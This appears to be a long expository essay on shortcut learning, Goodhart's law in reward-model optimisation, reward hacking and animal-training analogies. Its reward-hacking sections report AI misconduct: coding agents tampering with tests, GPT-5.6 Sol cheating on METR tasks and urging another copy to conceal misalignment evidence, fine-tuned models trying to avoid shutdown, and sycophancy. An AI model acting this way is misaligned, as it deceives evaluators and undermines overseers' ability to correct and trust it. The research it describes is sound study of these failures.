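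Brain scans provide a less clear-cut case. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, trained networks to distinguish 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 990 scans of healthy people of similar age and sex. The networks correctly classified about 71% of the whole-head scans, and about 82% after software had removed the skull. Accuracy stayed at about 82% when the skull-free scans were turned into black-and-white outlines, which removed the contrast between grey and white brain tissue.

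Tinauer and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, because the networks appeared to rely on the volume of the brain and on features that the skull-removal software had introduced. But Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use brain volume as a sign of the disease, so only the traces of the software clearly parallel the questioner's nod. The researchers also trained new networks for each kind of image, whereas Pfungst tested the same horse throughout. Their result shows that a network can do without the tissue contrast, but not that the original networks ignored it, although the similarity between the heatmaps gives some support to that claim.

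Language models train on such varied text that it is harder to tell which cues a test shares with their training data. Researchers can still test a model by removing information it ought to need. In 2024, Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave four language models the answer options from three multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. Some of their success may reflect real skill, since a clever reader can sometimes guess the question from the options.

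The same year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Nearly every number in an ordinary school problem matters, so using them all usually works. OpenAI's o1-preview did better than most, but its accuracy still fell by about 17 percentage points. Developers have since replaced all these models with much stronger ones, so the results do not show how common such errors are now.

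### Finding and fixing shortcuts

Pfungst had one horse to examine and could watch its questioners, whereas a developer may have a million pictures and no idea which cue to look for. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several ways of correcting image classifiers when data are scarce and the misleading cue is strong. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than those that don't. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which alters pictures slightly, in ways that change the network's answer, and adds them to the training data. Bender had helped develop that method, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

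Most of the methods also need someone to label which pictures contain the misleading cue. Labelling by hand is often impractical, and the program that Lapuschkin and colleagues used to sort heatmaps worked poorly on complicated cues and very rare exceptions.

Rare exceptions also make it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. If only two of the 200 pictures in a validation set show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, accuracy on those exceptions can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A developer who uses that figure to choose between methods is relying largely on luck.

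### Where the horse and the network differ

Hans and a neural network learn shortcuts for a similar reason. Von Osten rewarded the right number of taps, and a loss function rewards the right label, regardless of how the learner reached the answer. Animal psychologists call this unintended cue learning. Geirhos et al. repeat a colleague's story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by colour but were smelling the paint.

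Unlike a network, however, Hans got his cues from the people questioning him. A questioner who knew the answer gave him a new signal each time, so his method also worked for new questions. Keeping the answer from everyone present removed the cue. A network's cues are in the dataset before training begins, so they cannot be removed this way.

The cues may also be too widespread to remove. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. A metal marker that technicians place in the corner was an especially strong cue, but covering it would have left many others.

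Chatbots can resemble Hans more closely, because they have a questioner. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that assistants trained on human feedback often adjusted their answers to agree with opinions users had expressed. Keeping one's own opinion out of the question is therefore a sensible precaution, as it was with the horse. Agreeing with users in this way differs from exploiting a flawed reward during training, although a flawed reward may be the source of the habit.

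Pfungst's work came long before these experiments, but its influence on them is hard to measure. McCoy's test is called HANS, after the horse, and Lapuschkin's team repeated Pfungst's method almost step by step. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), researchers seldom define the Clever Hans effect formally. Delzer and Bender add that several research communities study the same problem under different names and mostly cite their own work. Many of these communities could have reached the same method through statistics, without the Clever Hans case.

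### Is a shortcut just a rule we did not want?

A critic could say that the network learned a valid rule. In the example of stars and moons, shape, position and the number of white pixels all predict the right answer, and nothing in the training data favours shape. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". They also note that people sometimes want a network to depart from human judgement, for instance when it could diagnose patients better than doctors.

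The critic is right that "shortcut" describes a mismatch between a rule and a purpose. But once someone states the purpose, whether the rule serves it is a factual question. If a pneumonia detector works in New York but fails in Indiana, its rule doesn't serve the purpose of detecting pneumonia in Indiana, whether or not we call the rule a shortcut.

Testing a network on data from another source does not catch every mismatch. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube, and this rule might work in every hospital. It would still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. To find the error, developers would have to test the network on X-rays taken before treatment.

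## Did Goodhart's and Campbell's laws predict what happens when a model is trained on a proxy?

A network that detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs learned to do so from existing X-rays. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own examples, so training on a proxy can move it further and further towards outputs that score well but are not what developers want. In the 1970s, Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell described a similar problem with the statistics that governments use to guide policy.

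Goodhart's and Campbell's laws predicted the main result of training a model hard enough on a proxy, which is that the score often keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. But Goodhart and Campbell were writing about people who change their behaviour, and a model's quality can fall without anyone trying to cheat. Their laws also give no way to tell a dangerous proxy from a safe one, though later mathematics partly provides one.

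### The original statements

Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. A central bank cannot set prices or spending directly, so it may try to steer them through something it can influence, such as the amount of money in circulation, if that has moved with them in the past. Goodhart warned that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something.

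*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates this with wedding rings. Suppose births rise and fall with ring sales a year or so earlier, because many couples buy rings, marry and then have children. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would probably fail, since couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. Goodhart's own reason was that past relationships depended on the policies in force at the time, so they might not survive a change of policy.

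Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator, such as a test score, to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. This goes further than Goodhart's claim. If a school drills its pupils for a test, the scores become a worse guide to what the pupils know, and the teaching may get worse too.

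Most papers on machine learning quote a later version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in 1997. This version covers far more than monetary policy, but it is too strong if taken literally. Pretraining makes cross-entropy loss a target, and a model's loss on new text is still a good measure of how well it predicts.

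### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people often group under Goodhart's name:

- Regressional: the proxy contains noise, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks lucky noise.
- Extremal: very high scores occur only in unusual conditions, where the proxy and the goal no longer go together. An instrument that measures ordinary winds correctly may give readings that are too low in a violent storm.
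- Causal: the attempt to raise the proxy changes or bypasses whatever linked it to the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the grades without teaching anyone anything.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

Manheim and Garrabrant say their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. Goodhart's warning is closest to the causal variant, and Campbell's is closest to the adversarial one. Regressional and extremal failures can happen without anyone reacting to the proxy, so they are the easiest to apply to a neural network.

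The regressional variant follows from simple statistics. Suppose that an answer has a true quality X and that a reward model reports X + Z, where Z is independent noise. If both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the expected quality of an answer with a score of s is:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, an answer's expected quality is half its score. An answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 points are expected to come from noise.

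Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 and a developer picks the answer with the highest score. With 10 answers to choose from, the chosen answer has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. With 1,000 answers, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. As the number of answers grows, the score overstates quality by more, but quality still improves.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that any inexact proxy has this effect, so no choice of measure avoids it. But the effect can't explain why true quality rose and then fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment. They note that if this kind of noise were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the proxy.

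### A rise and fall that fits a formula

Measuring that fall with human judges would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of the judges. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its comparisons of answers. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers had really improved.

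They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the best of n answers. To compare the results, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, using d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n this distance follows from n alone:

$$d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

With natural logarithms, d is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000, so using sixty times as many answers increases d by only 30%. In reinforcement learning, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

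If R is the gold score, counted from zero for the original model, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly speaking, α reflects how much the gold score gains from optimisation, and β how strongly the gain wears off. Each method has its own values. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β log d − β, which gives:

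| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe<sup>α/β − 1</sup> |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | e<sup>α/β</sup> |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. It returns to zero when d is 5, but that would take about 200 billion answers. Few developers would generate that many, so the number of answers needed limits how large d gets in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since more training steps keep increasing d.

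Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to the extremal variant. In their example, a reward model whose training data always favoured longer answers may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length well past the point where readers want it. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. This requires no intent to deceive, because the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that the reward model has scored too highly.

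Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood optimisation better, and training on more comparisons generally helped too. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, although a more capable policy might have been expected to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues tested only those two policy sizes, so this result may not generalise.

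They also tested a common precaution, a penalty on KL divergence. It did not raise the gold score that the model could reach at a given distance. It only kept the model from moving as far, much like ending training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Another common precaution, collecting fresh human judgements and retraining the reward model along the way, looks more promising. If developers do this k times at equal intervals, and α and β stay the same, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, or about 2.3βd for ten rounds. They had not tested this prediction.

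The experiment has several limits. Both the gold model and the proxies were versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared mistakes that people would not make. The gold model also gave perfectly consistent labels, unlike human judges. The experiment leaves out any gap between what people reward and what they want, which causes further trouble in practice. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

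Even so, a formula that predicts the course of the decline goes well beyond what Goodhart or Campbell offered. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on how far anyone optimises it. The best-of-n experiment is a partial counterexample, because a formula chosen from the early part of the curve described the later part. But Gao and colleagues could fit the formula only because they had the gold score. A developer who has only the proxy score sees it keep rising. Maier, Maier and David's argument is therefore strongest for tasks where even experts cannot judge the results.

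### Why rare, large errors matter most

An answer can get a very high score because it is excellent or because the proxy's error is large. Which is more likely depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Extreme errors are rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, but much rarer in a light-tailed one, such as the normal distribution.

A made-up proxy shows the effect. Suppose that the true quality of answers is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy reports it exactly, except that one answer in 1,000 happens to trigger a bug that adds 10 points. A developer keeps only answers that score above some cutoff:

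| Cutoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of kept answers that trigger the bug (%) | 0.6 | 4 | 43 | 97 | 100 |
| Average true quality of kept answers | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A stricter cutoff helps at first, but beyond 2, answers that trigger the bug begin to replace the good ones, until the developer does hardly better than picking at random. In this version the bug is equally likely to affect good and bad answers. If the answers that trigger it had an average quality of −3 instead, the answers selected with a cutoff of 4 would average about −2.8, far worse than not selecting.

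El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several cases in which the proxy is the goal plus an independent error. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal cannot exceed 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal rises and then levels off, so further optimisation is useless but harmless. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher proxy scores can go with lower values of the goal.

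Their rule of thumb for this heavy-tailed case is that selecting anything narrower than about the top half may be counterproductive, even if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

If the errors are independent of quality, selection at worst leaves quality roughly where it started. Optimisation can make things worse than before only if the largest errors tend to fall on bad answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the goal's value can then fall without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi examine another such case, in which the goal drops to its lowest possible value. It dropped faster when the errors had a lighter tail, the reverse of the usual pattern. So the tail determines the outcome when errors are independent of quality, but when they depend on quality, the form of that dependence also matters.

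Majka and El-Mhamdi call the harmless case "benign" Goodhart. The correlation between the proxy and the goal disappears among the top scores, yet the goal keeps rising. The measure is no longer informative in Strathern's sense, but it is still safe to use as a target.

The penalty on KL divergence can also fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) imagine a model that behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. Its average reward can be arbitrarily high while the KL divergence stays close to zero, because the model has hardly changed, and its answers are on average no better than before. They call this outcome catastrophic, although the model is no worse than when it started. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty allows quality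 to rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings that one of the reward models would rate unusually highly. The best string they found was so improbable that a language model using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 units of KL divergence while raising its average reward by less than 0.03 points.

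This suggests that some learned rewards are safer than Strathern's wording implies. But Kwa and colleagues tested only two fairly small reward models, and they concede that real errors are probably not independent of quality. The earlier OpenAI experiment supports that concession. Quality declined there, so the proxies' errors could not have been both light-tailed and independent of quality.

### Rewards for reasoning and for sounding like a lawyer

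Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the result, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward can still be hacked, because a program that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess with an invented justification as much as a sound proof. If another AI model is the judge, the trained model can learn to appeal to that judge's biases.

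Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the task. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that this has happened in real training runs, where coding agents learned to overwrite or tamper with the tests meant to check their code. These agents changed the measurement instead of doing the work, like a teacher who alters grades. Tampering with tests differs from learning a shortcut in the data, which doesn't affect how the network is scored.

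Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no questions about law. Their crude proxy reward depended on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, but not on whether the answer was correct. During training the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward, which they recorded but did not train on, stayed flat near zero.

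The flat line conceals a collapse. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On 320 test questions, the model gave these results before and after training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form (%) | 90.0 | 10.9 |
| Correct when it gave one (%) | 55.6 | 65.7 |
| Correct out of all questions (%) | 50.0 | 7.2 |
| Average true reward, calculated from these figures | 0.10 | 0.03 |

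Wrong answers had been cancelling out most of the correct ones, so when both nearly disappeared, the average true reward hardly moved. Someone who monitored only that reward would have missed that the model had almost stopped answering. The rise in accuracy among the remaining answers means little, because there were only about 35.

Sahoo and Shenk call the result strategic abstention and argue that never committing to an answer is the best response to this kind of reward. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the answer may have been cut off as replies grew to fill the limit. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but the model had to stop after 256 tokens and was instructed to put the answer last. They could have separated the two explanations by testing the trained model with a higher token limit, but they left that for later. They also ran the training only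 once and turned off the mode in which Qwen3 reasons at length, so the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning models in particular.

Unlike the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this one showed no early improvement. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run. Optimising a proxy can help only if it tracks the goal to some extent, and this proxy rewarded only appearances.

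One of Sahoo and Shenk's warning signs also failed. It was a score meant to detect answers that looked more lawyerly than they were, but it depended almost entirely on length. As the model learned to fill the word limit, its score also rose close to the maximum, where the score no longer separated good answers from bad. A check on reward hacking therefore has to measure something the reward does not already encourage.

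### When a model cheats on the benchmark

Campbell's law fits benchmarks better than reward models. Companies, customers and governments use benchmark results to make decisions, much as they use the social indicators Campbell had in mind. An evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems independently, shows how much a score can depend on how evaluators treat cheating.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It considered the model to be cheating if it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task prohibited. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model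 it had tested with the same basic set-up.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | Over 270 | Not stated |

Counting cheats as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes rewards the wrong skill. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper limit is more than five working years. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

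The spread of estimates reflects the test as well as the model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so any estimate in that range would be unstable even for a model that didn't cheat. METR also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

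In 2022 Gao and colleagues wrote that their models were not powerful enough for the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, in which the policy manipulates the proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold once models became powerful enough. A model that packages exploits in its submissions to reveal a hidden test suite comes much closer to that description. Campbell expected people to corrupt an indicator because they had something to gain from it. METR's evaluation does not establish whether GPT-5.6 Sol had a comparable aim or had learned in training that such tricks are rewarded, but the score is equally unreliable either way.

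### From harmless hacks to other misconduct

Goodhart and Campbell both expected the damage from targeting a measure to be limited to the measure and the activity it tracks. Corrupting an exam makes its results worthless and may harm teaching, but nobody would expect it to make the pupils violent. Taylor and colleagues found early evidence that in language models the damage can spread to unrelated behavior.

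"School of Reward Hacks" collected more than a thousand examples of reward hacking on small, harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions, and fine-tuned several models to imitate them. The models then hacked rewards in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. One of them, GPT-4.1, also misbehaved in ways unrelated to rewards, including fantasizing about setting up a dictatorship and trying to avoid being shut down.

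The models in this study copied hacks that researchers had written into their training data, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning would have to discover hacks itself. Taylor and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say it needs to be confirmed with more realistic tasks and training methods. If it is confirmed, a small flaw in a reward could matter even when the task is trivial.

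Training models not to show such behaviour relies on another proxy, the visible signs of misconduct. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that problems like this were still visible. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since doing so might teach a model to hide its intentions. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection.

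## Do systems trained by reward behave as animal trainers would expect?

Animal trainers knew long before AI developers that rewarding one behavior can produce a different one. A trainer cannot explain a task to a pig, and can only choose which of its actions to reward with food. Developers who train a model by reward are in a similar position, and have been surprised in some of the same ways.

Systems trained by reward behave partly as animal trainers would expect. Bonuses for partial progress help agents learn hard tasks, although a careless bonus teaches the wrong behaviour. Rewards unrelated to behaviour can still change it in both language models and pigeons, and the result depends heavily on the learner's existing tendencies. The systems least resemble animals when it comes to instinctive drift, the tendency of a trained animal to slide towards behaviour natural to its species. Language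 models can lose what fine-tuning taught them, but in the main experiments this happened after researchers trained them on opposite examples.

### Rewarding successive approximations

Shaping means rewarding closer and closer approximations to a behaviour that the learner would hardly ever produce by chance. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows, museums and television commercials, used shaping to teach a raccoon to put coins in a metal box (*The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland, 1961). They first fed him for picking up a single coin. Then they brought in the box and fed him only when he dropped the coin into it, and finally they required two coins for each reward.

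Reinforcement learning needs something similar when rewards are rare. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and it has nothing to learn from until its first success. A bonus for partial progress gives it an earlier signal.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they gave the agent a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles, because part of every circle took it closer and earned the bonus again.

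Trainers usually avoid this problem by raising the requirement as the animal improves. Once the box was introduced, the raccoon could no longer earn food just by picking up coins, whereas the bicycle agent could always keep earning its bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that reinforcement learning had recently adapted ideas from behavioural psychology for problems like theirs, so the success of shaping in machines doesn't independently confirm what trainers knew.

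### A bonus that an agent cannot farm

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Their method gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that might measure how close the state is to the goal. For each move from s to a new state s′, the agent receives this bonus:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

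The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>.

Suppose the bicycle goes round a loop of four points, A, B, C and D, with potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 1. C is closest to the goal. The table compares a bonus of 1 for every move closer with the bonus from the formula, using γ = 0.9.

| Move | Bonus for moving closer | Bonus from the formula | The same, discounted to the start of the lap |
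|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| C to D | 0 | −1.10 | −0.89 |
| D to A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.73 |
| Whole lap | 2 | | 0 |

Under the simple bonus, every lap adds another 2 points before discounting, so riding in circles can bring more reward than reaching the goal. Under the formula, the agent loses the points it gained by approaching the goal when it moves away again.

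The same cancellation happens on any route, with or without a loop. Adding up the discounted bonuses from a starting state s₀ gives:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)+\dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does, so the bonus changes every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

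Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the rewards other than rescaling them or adding a bonus derived from a potential may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that did not come from a potential.

Under the theorem, the bonus does not change which policy is best, but the agent may still take a long time to find that policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with the bonus makes the same updates as an agent that gets no bonus but starts with the potential added to its estimates of future reward. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess about which situations are promising, and experience can correct a bad guess. Food differs from this bonus because an animal wants food for its own sake.

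### Skinner's pigeons

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. He reported that the birds developed odd routines, such as walking anticlockwise or swinging their heads, and he called this behaviour superstition. He thought that food had happened to arrive just after some movement and had strengthened it. The bird then made the movement more often, so the next delivery was more likely to follow it too. One pigeon made its movement more than 10,000 times before it stopped.

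The psychologist Kenneth Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that Skinner's report left out the number of birds, the number of sessions and how Skinner had identified the movements.

John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment more carefully in 1971 with six pigeons. In one version, food came every 12 seconds. On Skinner's account, whatever a bird did just before the food arrived should have become more common. During the first seven sessions, Bird 49 spent more than 90% of the last two seconds before food arrived with its head in the food dispenser. It then abruptly switched to pecking the wall around the dispenser, which remained its main behaviour in those seconds for the next 29 sessions. The other five birds made a similar switch.

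Accidental timing cannot explain why the birds replaced a frequent act that came just before food with one that had been rare. Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that hunger and the approach of feeding time bring out behaviour related to food, and that rewards then select from this limited set. Just after a meal, when more food was unlikely, the birds turned to other activities. On this view, a reward given regardless of what the animal does still has predictable effects, because the animal's history and situation determine what it is likely to try.

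### Habits and useless reasoning steps

Language models can pick up habits from rewards in a way that Skinner would have recognised. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that every token in an answer then gets the same credit. If the answer is right, training strengthens a pointless remark in it as much as the calculation that solved the problem.

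If the remark is equally common in right and wrong answers, its credit averages out over many examples. But if it appears more often in right answers early in training, perhaps because the model makes it when writing out its steps carefully, training will make it more common. The remark may then persist after the model has learned to solve the problem without those steps, because nothing penalises it. Part of a model's written reasoning could therefore be left over from earlier in training. Researchers can test a suspected step by deleting it and checking whether the answer changes.

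Luck alone can also create a preference. Chen and colleagues analysed a policy that chooses between two actions while a coin toss decides the reward, so neither action is better. If the policy initially chooses each action between about 18% and 82% of the time, small updates make it more one-sided on average, which fits Skinner's account. If it starts outside that range, they make it less one-sided on average, which doesn't fit his account.

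### Can random rewards teach mathematics?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to Skinner's on a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems but assigned the rewards at random. The model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, so most of the improvement did not require knowing which answers were right.

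Qwen often wrote computer code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. When it was trained with rewards that carried no information, the share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. Such rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. The rewards had apparently strengthened a useful habit Qwen already had, which is closer to Staddon and Simmelhag's account than to Skinner's. Researchers disagree about how this happened.

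Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. A typical limit of 20% lets a token's probability rise from 50% to 60%, but from 1% to only 1.2%. Likely tokens can therefore gain more probability, which could favour habits the model already has.

Chen and colleagues tested this by switching clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping also affected only about one token in a thousand. They calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the ordinary signal is random here and tends to cancel out over many updates, while a small bias in one direction can add up.

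Memorisation is another possible explanation for the gains from random rewards. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports these figures and adds that the gains largely disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

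Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the model. They tracked perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. While Qwen trained on rewards for incorrect answers, its perplexity fell on the right answers to MATH-500 questions but rose on the full text of questions and answers. Llama showed no such split. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark that Qwen had probably not seen, perplexity stayed high and accuracy improved only slightly. They also found a group of units in the middle layers that they could adjust to strengthen or weaken the effect of memorised answers. This is good evidence that memorisation contributed to Qwen's gains, but memorisation cannot explain gains on problems that no model has seen.

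Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that random rewards do less harm to a model that is already good at the task. Suppose that n of a group of G answers are right. True rewards would give the right answers a combined advantage over the group's average of n(G − n)/G. With random rewards, the expected loss compared with this is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and only 1.75 if 14 are right. But the loss always equals the whole signal, so random rewards leave no signal on average, however good the model is. The formula explains why a strong model loses less, but not where an improvement would come from.

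Their experiments give the explanation more support. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also improved with random rewards, while a smaller Qwen mathematics model did not improve in the same way. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. They conclude that contamination does not account for the effect. However, they say that both the original Llama model and the stronger reasoning model show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the Llama result cannot rule it out.

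Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### The same random rewards for two learners

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem of memorised answers by generating new arithmetic problems. They studied two saved versions of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One was saved at the end of pretraining and the other shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training the model on a further mixture of text with more high-quality and task-focused material.

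Each version wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both versions on both sets, 16 times each, so both received the same answers and rewards.

| Version that wrote the answers | Version that learned from them | Accuracy before (%) | Best run afterwards (%) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
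| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from both sets. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many of the answers are right, but that was the same for both learners within each set, so something about the learner must also matter.

The best runs make the effect look more dependable than it is. In the second row, the run that reached 80% accounts for nearly all of the average gain, and the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. The result in the last row is more dependable, because the average would still be close to 12 points without the best run.

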